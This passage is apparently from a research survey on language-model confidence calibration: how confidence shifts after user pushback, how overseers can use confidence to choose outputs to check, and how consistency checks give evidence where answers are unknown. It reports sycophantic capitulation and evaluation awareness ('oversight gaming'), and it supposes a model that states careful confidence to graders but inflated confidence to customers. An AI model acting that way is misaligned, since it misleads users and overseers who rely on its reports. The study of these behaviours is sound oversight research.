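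where $c_t^i$ is the network's confidence at turn $t$ and $\text{acc}_{tk}$ is the accuracy of the bin that contains the answer. Bin accuracy stands in for ECE@T because ECE@T involves sorting answers into bins, which gives the training procedure no gradient to follow.

MTCal cut Llama's ECE@2 on TriviaQA to 0.023, from 0.264 for sequence likelihood. Across all three models and question sets, MTCal's ECE@2 was between 0.023 and 0.092 in the main results. A version that pooled all turns did much worse after the first objection (turn 2). For Llama on TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.213 at that turn, even though it was only 0.084 over the whole set of conversations.

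The Brier score improved less, from 0.222 to 0.200 for Llama on TriviaQA. The training target is the same for every answer in a bin, so a network that learned it perfectly would output only the accuracy of answers at each level of likelihood and each turn. MTCal therefore mainly corrects the percentages and probably adds little information about which answers are wrong.

MTCal needs access to hidden states, which rules out closed models, and it needs labelled conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on the other two sets, but this test changed only the questions and kept the same kinds of objections. A network trained on conversations with random objections would probably need new labelled conversations for users who object mainly to mistakes.

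They also used MTCal to guide what the model writes, in a method called ConfChat. At each step, ConfChat scores the five most probable next tokens, weighting the token's probability at 40% and MTCal's confidence at 60%. From the second turn on, it also counts the scores from the first turn. Accuracy held up better under repeated objections, but the method is designed to favour the original answer. It might also make the model reject good corrections, which this experiment hardly tests.

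### Challenges with and without an answer

A message such as "That's wrong, it was 1859" both challenges the model and supplies an answer. Tran tested these two parts separately. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong, and then received one of several second messages:

| Second message | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
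| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Right answer alone | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Challenge with right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Wrong answer alone | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Challenge with wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

(Most of the 15 right answers apparently lost when the user challenged the model and supplied the right answer are marking errors.)

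Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer supplied rather than the challenge. This fits the cases where the model was wrong at first, since supplying the right answer worked about as well without a challenge as with one. It fits less well where the model was right at first. The model abandoned 60% of its right answers after a challenge that supplied no answer, more than after a challenge that came with a wrong answer.

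Supplying the right answer also helped most on other models and question sets. In every full-size comparison Tran kept, it repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Models differed more in how they handled wrong suggestions. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B corrected 48 wrong answers when the user supplied the right one and gave up 56 right answers when the user suggested a wrong one. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, corrected 50 and gave up 8, so it seems to have been somewhat able to tell good corrections from bad ones.

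Tran's models answered in a short phrase, which may be why they corrected so few wrong answers after a bare challenge. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave models either 96 or 1,024 tokens to reply to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. With the short limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and lost 8% of its right ones, and its overall accuracy didn't change significantly. With the long limit, it corrected 43% and lost 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Qwen3-8B also gained accuracy with the long limit, but the change for OLMo 2 7B was too small to distinguish from zero.

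Mistakes are easier to correct in multiple choice, because a model that drops its wrong answer and picks one of the other three options at random will be right a third of the time. Tran's open questions have no options to guess from, so the difference in format may explain part of the difference in results.

Lee also gives a formula for when a challenge helps. If it repairs a share $c$ of wrong answers and destroys a share $k$ of right ones, a model with accuracy $a$ gains

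$$(1-a)c-ak,$$

which is positive only if $a<c/(c+k)$. With Qwen3-4B's rates on MMLU, the limit is 76%. A model with the same rates that was already right 90% of the time would lose about 8 points. Even challenges that let a model reason at length can therefore make it less accurate if it was accurate to begin with.

Lee didn't measure calibration after the challenge, but confidence before it partly predicted which right answers would be kept. For Qwen3-4B with the long limit, confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 for separating the right answers the model kept from those it abandoned. The model still abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given at least 90% confidence.

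### Four signals in the same conversations

Tran measured four confidence signals on the same answers. The table shows how they changed when the user challenged Qwen2.5-7B and supplied a wrong answer. It covers the 195 questions where the model gave a readable stated confidence both before and after the challenge.

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
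| P(True) | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.85 → 0.65 |

The same pushback message lowered ECE for stated confidence, nearly doubled it for sequence likelihood and barely changed it for P(True). A researcher who recorded only one of these signals could have concluded that pushback improves calibration, worsens it or has little effect, depending on the signal.

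The improvement in the calibration of stated confidence is partly misleading. Before the challenge, stated confidence averaged 28% and accuracy was 59%. Afterwards, they were 10% and 44%, so the average shortfall grew slightly, from 31 to 34 points. ECE fell because the model was sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident before the challenge, but almost uniformly underconfident afterwards. However, its stated confidence did get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

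P(True) still predicted correctness after pushback because it fell by 85 points on average when the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The model adopted the new answer while assigning it a low probability of being true. An overseer with access to P(True) could have caught many of these switches, at least in this small test.

These results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested the same model on the same question set. Zhang and colleagues found that the ECE of stated confidence rose by 0.15, whereas Tran found that it fell by 0.12. Zhang and colleagues also found that the ECE of P(True) rose. The studies used different questions, objections and prompts for eliciting confidence, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Both found that sequence likelihood became less calibrated, so that conclusion is safer.

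The signals also diverged when the user only asked the model to answer again. On average, stated confidence fell by 10 points, while sequence likelihood rose by 14 and the probe's score by 15. The request added no evidence, so a consistent confidence signal would not have changed. Only P(True) stayed nearly constant, changing by less than 1 point on average. The probe's score rose by 38 points on wrong answers that stayed wrong. Tran had trained the probe to identify correct first answers, but in later turns its score seemed to track whichever answer the model kept.

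Several of these findings are specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Its stated confidence fell after all four main kinds of message on every question set, but no other model family showed the same pattern, and Phi-4's rose each time. The probe's rise on persistent errors initially appeared in every model. When Tran scored the probe only on questions not used to train it, the effect remained clear for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, but not for four other models. Both of Tran's preregistered predictions also failed, so the comparison of signals is exploratory. One prediction was that stated confidence would rise after misleading persuasion, but it fell by 17 points. Disagreement between the signals recurred across models, though its pattern varied.

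### Errors that survive a second request

All 81 of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were still wrong after the first request to answer again, so Tran treated them as persistent errors and tried to correct them. Repeating the request up to turn 5 corrected two, and continuing to turn 10 corrected one more. Asking in a fresh chat corrected none, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Tran always took the most probable token, so the same question in a new chat should produce nearly the same reply. Random sampling might have corrected a few errors.

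Tran also let the model abstain if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times. If the remaining correct answers stayed correct, about 90% of the answers it gave would be correct, but it would answer only a quarter of the questions.

Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the persistent errors, depending on the phrasing. This is little help to an overseer who doesn't know the right answer, and the earlier results show that these models also adopt many wrong answers.

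Tran therefore also tested evidence from documents. On four models, a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, compared with 2% to 12% for a sentence that didn't. On questions the models had been answering correctly, sentences without the answer reduced accuracy from 100% to 78% in two models, 65% in a third and 30% in the fourth.

Two preregistered replications, which together covered four models, supported the main result. Every message that didn't supply an answer repaired less than 15% of the persistent errors, the limit Tran had set in advance. Under a different marking method, one of these messages reached exactly 15% for Llama 3 8B. The marking method also affected the measured repair rate for messages that supplied an answer, because Mistral-7B sometimes mentioned the right answer only to reject it. When a language model read Mistral's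 full replies, the repair rate for one phrasing fell from 71% to 25%.

None of the persistent-error tests included an instruction to reason step by step. Lee's results suggest that such an instruction could matter, but Lee didn't separately examine errors that persisted after a second request.

### Follow-up messages without disagreement

Conversations can also change a model's confidence when nobody objects. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* gave Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters a series of helpful clues, for example about a city they had to guess. The study measures calibration with InfoECE. It divides each conversation by how far it has progressed, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the $B$ stages:

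$$\text{InfoECE}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Despite its name, InfoECE can't replace ECE@T, because it doesn't separate answers by confidence. For example, half the answers at some stage could have 100% confidence and all be wrong, while the other half have 0% confidence and are all right. Average confidence would then equal accuracy, so InfoECE would be 0 even though ECE@T would be 1.

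Stated confidence and P(True) did badly even by this lenient measure, usually scoring between 0.4 and 0.8. The study proposes P(Sufficient) instead, the probability the model gives to the clues being enough to show that its answer is the only correct one. The InfoECE of P(Sufficient) was 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B on the city game, but often above 0.3 for other models and games.

The researchers also replaced some clues with an empty exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering "Yes". Confidence should not have changed, but on the city game P(True) rose by 15 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 12 for Llama 3.1 8B. P(Sufficient) fell from 14% to 3% for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers count that fall as a success because the method penalizes useless turns. It is also an error by the standard of confidence consistency, since the model's earlier clues were as good as before.

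Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested neutral follow-ups on stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions and then received four follow-ups, such as requests to elaborate or explain their reasoning. Claude's average confidence fell by 3.2 points ($p=0.029$), contrary to the prediction that confidence would rise. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, but neither change was significant. No model's confidence changed on factual questions. Claude's decline came almost entirely from five open-ended questions, so it is weak evidence of a general tendency.

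The same study reports large changes in ECE, but they look like scoring errors. When Gemini answered the questions in separate new sessions, its reported ECE fell from 0.327 in the first to 0.005 in the second, even though the model couldn't have learned anything between them. A scorer who marked the five open-ended questions wrong and the other ten right would get an ECE of about 0.33, since the model was nearly certain of every answer. The reported rise for GPT-5.2, from 0.355 to 0.629, is therefore not good evidence that neutral follow-ups damage calibration.

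### Training a model to be sycophantic

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to give in to users does lasting damage to its calibration, and found no collapse. The training rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using words such as "definitely". On 1,000 MMLU questions, the model's ECE was 0.097 before this training and 0.103 after it. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance 38% of the time.

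It doesn't rule one out either. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, because in a check beforehand the model corrected the planted answer in two of three cases. The calibration test also used isolated questions, with no user expressing an opinion. A sycophantic model could pass it and still become badly overconfident when someone disagrees.

Sahoo argues that the training left some miscalibration that a standard correction couldn't remove, because the corrected ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a model trained on right answers. But the original model's corrected ECE was 0.060, worse than both.

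### Disagreement from other models

In some systems, the objections come from other models debating the same question. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by 10.5 points during debates that ended in a wrong answer and 5.5 points during those that ended in a right one. Confidence in the right answers started higher and so had less room to rise, but confidence in the wrong answers still ended near 90%.

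Debate improved discrimination slightly in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debating models with models that revised their answers alone. On hard arithmetic problems, a Llama model was 9.3 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it worked alone, and 7.4 points when it debated. Confidence still seems to be a poor guide to who is right after other models object, even where debate improves discrimination.

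### The leading models of 2026

No published study seems to report ECE after pushback for a leading model of 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Tran's largest had 32 billion. Stronger models start out better calibrated on isolated questions. On ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured ECEs of 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Llama 3.1 8B's sequence likelihood also had an ECE below 0.07 on TriviaQA before the first objection, so a low initial ECE does not guarantee a low one after pushback.

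Two studies come close to measuring whether confidence still predicts correctness after pushback. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four leading models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and also asked for their confidence. But they challenged the models and asked for confidence in separate conversations, so they can't compare confidence before and after a challenge. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, recorded how 14 models responded to 2,310 challenges. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of cases, compared with 40% for an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. The study measured neither confidence nor whether the claims were right, so GPT-5.2's low rate may mean that its claims were usually correct or that it rarely abandons a claim even when it is wrong.

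Alnasser and colleagues' results also show that a user can't tell how confident a model is from whether it apologizes. The models apologized in a third of their replies, and in 59% of those they kept their original claim.

Outside researchers can't repeat all of Tran's measurements on current closed models, because sequence likelihood and P(True) require token probabilities, which developers can't always see. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google stopped as of Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Stated confidence doesn't require them, so researchers could measure its ECE@2 on any of these models by objecting to an answer and asking for a new percentage.

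## Using confidence to decide which outputs people check

An overseer who can check any answer, but not every answer, has to decide which ones are worth the effort. If a check costs $k$ and an uncaught error costs $L$, accepting an answer with confidence $c$ has an expected cost of $(1-c)L$. Assuming that a check always finds and fixes the error, it is worth paying for when

$$1-c>\frac{k}{L}.$$

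If a check costs $5 and an uncaught error costs $100, the overseer should check every answer with less than 95% confidence. If the error costs $1,000, the cut-off rises to 99.5%.

Reviewers also make mistakes, so *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a probability $r$ that an answer is still wrong after review. A check is then worthwhile when $c<1-r-k/L$, so if reviewers leave 3% of answers wrong, the first cut-off falls from 95% to 92%. Using the same $r$ for every answer is a simplification, because people also tend to do worse on harder cases.

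For this rule, calibration matters little except near the cut-off. If a model reports 40% confidence for answers that are right 60% of the time, the overseer checks them either way. But if answers at 96% confidence are right only 85% of the time, the overseer saves 5 dollars by skipping each check and loses 15 dollars on average from errors. Expected calibration error averages over all levels of confidence, so it is a poor measure of calibration near the cut-off.

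Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, matters more than calibration for deciding what to check. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and each check costs $5. If the model reports 80% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the overseer has to check all 1,000 to find the errors, which costs $5,000. With perfect discrimination, the overseer would need only 200 checks, which would cost $1,000.

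A reviewer with time to check 50 answers out of 1,000 needs only a ranking of the answers by confidence. A firm with labelled examples can also find a good cut-off when the percentages are wrong, although no cut-off can make up for a poor ranking. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) chooses a cut-off for content moderation by calculating review costs from moderators' hours and pay, then optimizing the cut-off on held-out decisions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration once a model is in use, and that may be right for someone reading a single percentage.

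When some errors cost more than others, the overseer should rank answers by the expected saving from checking them, $(1-c)L-k$, rather than by confidence alone. A drug dose at 90% confidence should be checked before a photo caption at 50% if a wrong dose costs $10,000 and a wrong caption costs $20. *Risk Is Not Review Value* makes this argument and adds that the reviewer must be able to do something about the error. On the paper's own benchmark, however, ranking by risk alone reduced exposure to wrong answers almost as well when reviewers could read 20% of the output.

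### How much checking confidence saves

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three open models on questions that require arithmetic with figures from company filings. If reviewers checked a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers, they would catch 20% of the errors by choosing answers at random, 37% by using P(True), and 45% by using a probe on the model's hidden states. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so even with a perfect ranking they would catch only about two thirds of the errors.

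Skipping a check because the samples agreed would have been risky. When all eight extra samples repeated an answer, it was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, these unanimous mistakes made up nearly two thirds of all errors.

A medical study instead measures the saving by fixing the error rate and counting the checks needed to reach it. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini work out when cancer patients moved from one line of treatment to the next. Clinicians had already judged all 136 cases, and the researchers simulated their review until no more than 5% of patients had an uncorrected mistake.

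| How patients were chosen for review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on earlier reviews | 44.6% |
| Only patients with mistakes | 29.8% |

The third method ignores what the model states. It groups similar treatment changes and estimates how often clinicians overturn the model's decision on each kind. If they have overturned $e$ of $n$ such decisions, and the estimate before counting those was $\pi$, the new estimate is

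$$\hat p=\frac{e+4\pi}{n+4}.$$

After 3 of 16 decisions are overturned, a starting estimate of 10% rises to 17%. The confidence therefore comes from the job itself rather than an earlier test. The simulation assumed that clinicians were always right, and nobody has yet reported the saving in live use.

### When wordings arrive at random

So far each answer has had one confidence, but a different wording of the question might have produced a different one. There is a good argument that a firm can ignore this if each question reaches the model once, in whatever wording the user chooses. The firm's total cost then depends on how many answers it checks and how many errors it misses, and both are averaged over the wordings that users send.

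If, under any one wording, each wrong answer among the same 1,000 has a 10% chance of passing the cut-off and each right answer has a 90% chance, the firm accepts 20 wrong answers and 720 right ones, so 2.7% of accepted answers are wrong. The firm pays $1,300 for 260 checks and loses $2,000 to errors.

These figures could come from a steady model, where the same 20 wrong answers pass under every wording, or from an unsteady one, where each of the 200 wrong answers passes under one wording in ten. The firm's expected cost is 3,300 dollars in both cases. An isolated-question test is enough to estimate that cost, provided its questions and wordings resemble those of real users. Asking each question five ways would add nothing to the estimate.

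This is the best argument for calibration on isolated questions, and it is strong as long as nobody chooses a question's wording because of the confidence it produces.

### Keeping the most confident of five replies

Now suppose someone asks each question in five wordings, gets the same answer each time, and keeps the reply with the highest confidence. If an answer's chance of passing under one wording doesn't depend on whether it passes under the others, a wrong answer fails all five times with probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$ and passes at least once with probability 0.41. About 82 wrong answers are then accepted, along with practically all 800 right ones, so 9.3% of the accepted answers are wrong.

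The five replies aren't the problem, since other ways of combining them work well:

| Accept an answer if it passes | Accepted | Wrong | Share wrong | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one wording, asked once | 740 | 20 | 2.7% | 3,300 |
| Under at least one of five | 882 | 82 | 9.3% | 8,780 |
| Under at least three of five | 795 | 2 | 0.2% | 1,200 |
| Under all five | 472 | 0 | 0.0% | 2,640 |

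(The costs include checks and missed errors, but not the extra computation.)

The results depend heavily on whether wrong answers pass independently under each wording. The steady model lets through 20 errors in every row because the same ones always pass. An intermediate model might have 10 wrong answers that pass under every wording and 190 that each pass 5.3% of the time. It would let through 20 errors under a single wording, about 55 under the second rule and 10 under the third. Real models make both persistent and inconsistent errors, so they probably lie in between.

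If someone asks each question several times and keeps the highest confidence, 20 errors go unchecked with the steady model and 82 with the unsteady one. The firm can find out which kind of model it has only by running a test that repeats questions.

This kind of selection can happen unintentionally. A user who dislikes a hedged reply may rephrase the question until the model sounds sure. Software that retries low-confidence answers, up to five attempts in total, and stops at the first confident one lets through the same 82 errors. If the records keep only the final reply, a reviewer will see a confident answer but not any earlier attempts.

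Choosing the most confident reply can still improve accuracy when the replies differ. *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks* (2025) prompted models to approach each question from several perspectives. Taking the most confident perspective gave an average score of 77.94, compared with 69.05 for a random choice. Selection changed the answer in that study, whereas in the five-wordings example it changes only whether anyone reads the answer. Selection can also improve answers while making their confidence more inflated. A firm that wants to keep the best of five replies should therefore measure the error rate of replies chosen that way and use it to set the cut-off.

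Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested a rule like the last one in the table. An AI system assessed synthetic job interviews, and if three versions of the same answer didn't all receive the same recommendation, all three went to further assessment. In the final test, the rule held back 11 recommendations, 10 of which had agreed with the reference judgment. In an earlier validation round, it held back 26, 15 of which had agreed.

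Whether ten unnecessary checks out of 11 are wasteful depends on $k/L$, the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. If a check cost 5 dollars, an error cost 100, and every disagreement with the reference were an error, checking would have cost 55 dollars to save 100 in the final test and 130 to save 1,100 in the validation round. The references came largely from AI, so these figures are only rough indications of how often the rule catches real mistakes.

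### Prompt tuning and training for confidence

Automated prompt tuning repeats the selection on a larger scale. A program proposes new instructions for a model, scores them on a set of questions and keeps the best. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, then compared each final score with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. With 16 questions, the measured gains from two existing tools, GEPA and MIPROv2, were 26 and 7 points too high.

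Those scores were accuracies, but a developer who tunes a prompt to reduce errors above the cut-off will have a similar problem, because such errors are rare. In the running example, a test with 100 questions would contain about 20 wrong answers, of which 2 would pass the cut-off. By chance, an ordinary prompt would show no such errors 12% of the time. If a developer tried ten equally good prompts and their results were independent, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one showed no such errors.

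The remedy is to score the chosen prompt on new questions. Hu and Tang found that using 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. More questions won't help a developer who tunes for the share of answers that pass without checking which are right, because the search will favour the wording that makes the model sound most confident.

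Developers can choose a prompt's wording to improve calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence reduced overconfidence across several benchmarks.

Training that rewards confidence changes the model itself. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards that need no answer key, including one for agreeing with the majority of the model's own samples. Let $p$ be the share of samples that give the majority answer. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds:

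$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model near its earlier behaviour. If the factor is 4, agreement rises from 60% to 86% and then 96%. Whether the answer is right doesn't enter the formula.

The experiments showed the same pattern, but more gradually. On about 17,000 mathematics problems, a small Qwen model at first improved as much as one trained on the right answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the decline, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps. In a separate test on 25 single problems, training that rewarded certainty changed whether the model's answer was right for only three of them. For the other 22, it made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

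*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports a threshold in the number of training problems. Above it, the model collapsed into giving every problem the same answer, so its self-assessed reward reached the maximum while its accuracy fell to chance. Training on 128 problems or fewer didn't cause a collapse, and models that started out confident enough never collapsed.

Rewarding right answers doesn't fully avoid the difficulty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of reinforcement learning that scores whole responses as right or wrong. For example, a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right earns the most reward by giving that answer every time, so agreement among its samples rises to 100%.

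Developers can add a reward for calibrated confidence during training, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models tend to start out stating a few high confidence values and rarely try low ones. Training then changes how often the model states each of those values until its average confidence matches its accuracy, without teaching it to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. People who rank outputs by confidence to decide which to check therefore get percentages that are more accurate on average, but a ranking that is little better than before.

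### From a test to real use

Even a properly run test may not predict the error rate on the answers a firm will receive. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an AI judge that passes a case to a stronger model when it isn't confident in its own verdict. Among verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 2.1% were wrong on one benchmark and 6.5% on another. A firm that can tolerate a 5% error rate could use that threshold on the first benchmark but not the second, although the 6.5% figure is based on only nine errors.

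Question difficulty probably explains some of these changes. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 88% while accuracy was 79%, and that confidence varied less than accuracy with question difficulty. If users ask harder questions than those in the test, accuracy will fall faster than confidence, and more errors will pass the cut-off.

Discrimination can also get worse. When Wang trained the probe on one set of financial questions and used it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, enough to erase its advantage over the model's ordinary output signals. The answers in both sets are numbers from company reports, so the drop could well be larger in a move from finance to law. A test of single questions also doesn't cover the fifth turn of a conversation in which the user has objected twice, and pushback can change both accuracy and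 confidence.

Models may also behave differently because they recognize that they are being tested. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that this evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about other settings. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses the narrower term "oversight gaming" when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure.

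Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise examines awareness of graders during training. It rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so if that reasoning doesn't mention a test, this may be only weak evidence that the model was unaware of one.

This evidence concerns behaviour such as respecting security limits. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether models state different confidence when they recognize a test. If a model reported careful percentages to a grader and higher ones to customers, a cut-off chosen in the laboratory would send too few of its outputs to people for checking.

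The best protection is to check a random sample of the accepted answers as well as the doubtful ones, because reviewing only low-confidence answers would never reveal that the error rate among answers above the cut-off had risen. In the running example, 200 random checks would find about 5 errors if users asked once, and about 19 if someone kept the highest of five confidences. The sample reflects the real mix of questions, wordings and conversation lengths. A model also can't easily behave differently for the audit, because the overseer draws the sample after the model has answered.

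### Whether confidence helps human checkers

Confidence can also be shown to people alongside an answer, or written into the answer itself, in the hope that they will notice more errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach in *Justified or Just Convincing?* They ranked responses by confidence and rephrased the least confident ones to sound uncertain, without changing the conclusion. Raters then judged whether each answer was right. The raters' scores gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to easy and hard cases.

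In most settings, the best results came from hedging all the responses or none of them, whereas useful hedging should have worked best when applied to only some. The improvement was usually below 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This held for token likelihood, stated confidence and P(True). Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to confidence scores that didn't separate wrong answers from right ones well enough. On factual questions, notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim improved results by 0.03 to 0.09.

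The raters in this experiment were language models, which had shown moderate agreement with 19 students on 40 mathematics problems (a kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The result is therefore indirect evidence about people. It also concerns hedged prose rather than a percentage beside the answer.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared an AI fact-checker with human raters on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI's confidence was the share of up to 50 samples that agreed with its verdict. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. When people decided the 280 cases where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, because people were right on 71.3% of those 280 cases and the AI on only 60.5%.

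If people had been right 80.6% of the time on every kind of case, they should have decided every case where the AI's confidence was below about 81%. The best cut-off was lower because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to report the gain, which may slightly overstate the gain, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

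The experiment then varied what people saw. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 cases from 69.3% to 73.3%, and with enough raters per case to take a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing the AI's verdict with its confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, and it made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI's confidence was at most 62% on all these cases, so people relied on the verdict too much even when the percentage was low. Showing the verdict without the confidence did not significantly reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the two results were too close to conclude that the percentage caused the drop.

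The benefit of assistance also changed with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Sending the low-confidence cases to people was still more accurate than using the AI alone, but showing raters the evidence no longer helped. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than unassisted raters.

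## Using consistency to judge answers nobody can check

Sending doubtful answers to people only helps if those people can tell right answers from wrong ones. For a forecast about 2050, nobody can yet do so. The argument for relying on consistency in such cases has five steps:

1. An overseer needs known answers to measure calibration.
2. The cases where people most need oversight often have none.
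3. An overseer can find contradictions between a model's answers without knowing which are right.
4. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong.
5. Consistency checks therefore provide evidence about a model even where nobody can measure its calibration.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) argues for using consistency to judge models that outperform the people evaluating them. In one example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell which.

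When the answers in step 4 are probabilities, a contradiction puts a lower limit on the model's error. If a model gives the same claim 90% in one wording and 70% in another, the answers are 20 points apart, so at least one is off by 10 points or more. By the variance identity, their average Brier score is at least 0.01, whether or not the claim is true. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on the error, because a model that says 90% both times can still be badly wrong.

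Step 1 is slightly too strong, because for some sets of questions we know how many answers are true without knowing which ones. Exactly one of a claim and its denial is true, so a model's confidence over many such pairs should average 50%. If it averages 65%, the model is overconfident by 15 points on average, and its ECE over those statements is at least 0.15. Similarly, the models described earlier whose confidences in four answer options totalled at least 198% averaged at least 49.5% per option, when they should have averaged 25%. We can't use this method to identify which answers are wrong, or to measure calibration on the answers a model would choose to give.

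### Contradictions in a chess engine

Chess engines have long been much better than people, so Fluri and colleagues used one, Leela Chess Zero, as a test case. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The rules of chess guarantee that some pairs of positions have the same value. For example, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and castling isn't possible, and neither does playing the only legal move. The table shows how often Leela's ratings of equivalent positions differed.

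| Change to the position | Positions tested | Differed by over 0.1 | Differed by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The first row looks worst partly because it reports the largest difference among seven rotations and reflections, and because the positions were random arrangements of pieces. But some failures came from real games. In one, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered its estimate to 0% after that move was played.

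Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. An overseer who samples ordinary questions may therefore see far fewer contradictions than someone trying to exploit the model.

Even amateurs can recognize these mistakes, although they couldn't have judged either rating on its own. But a few contradictions are weak evidence about overall ability, since Leela would still beat any human player.

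### Measuring inconsistency by arbitrage

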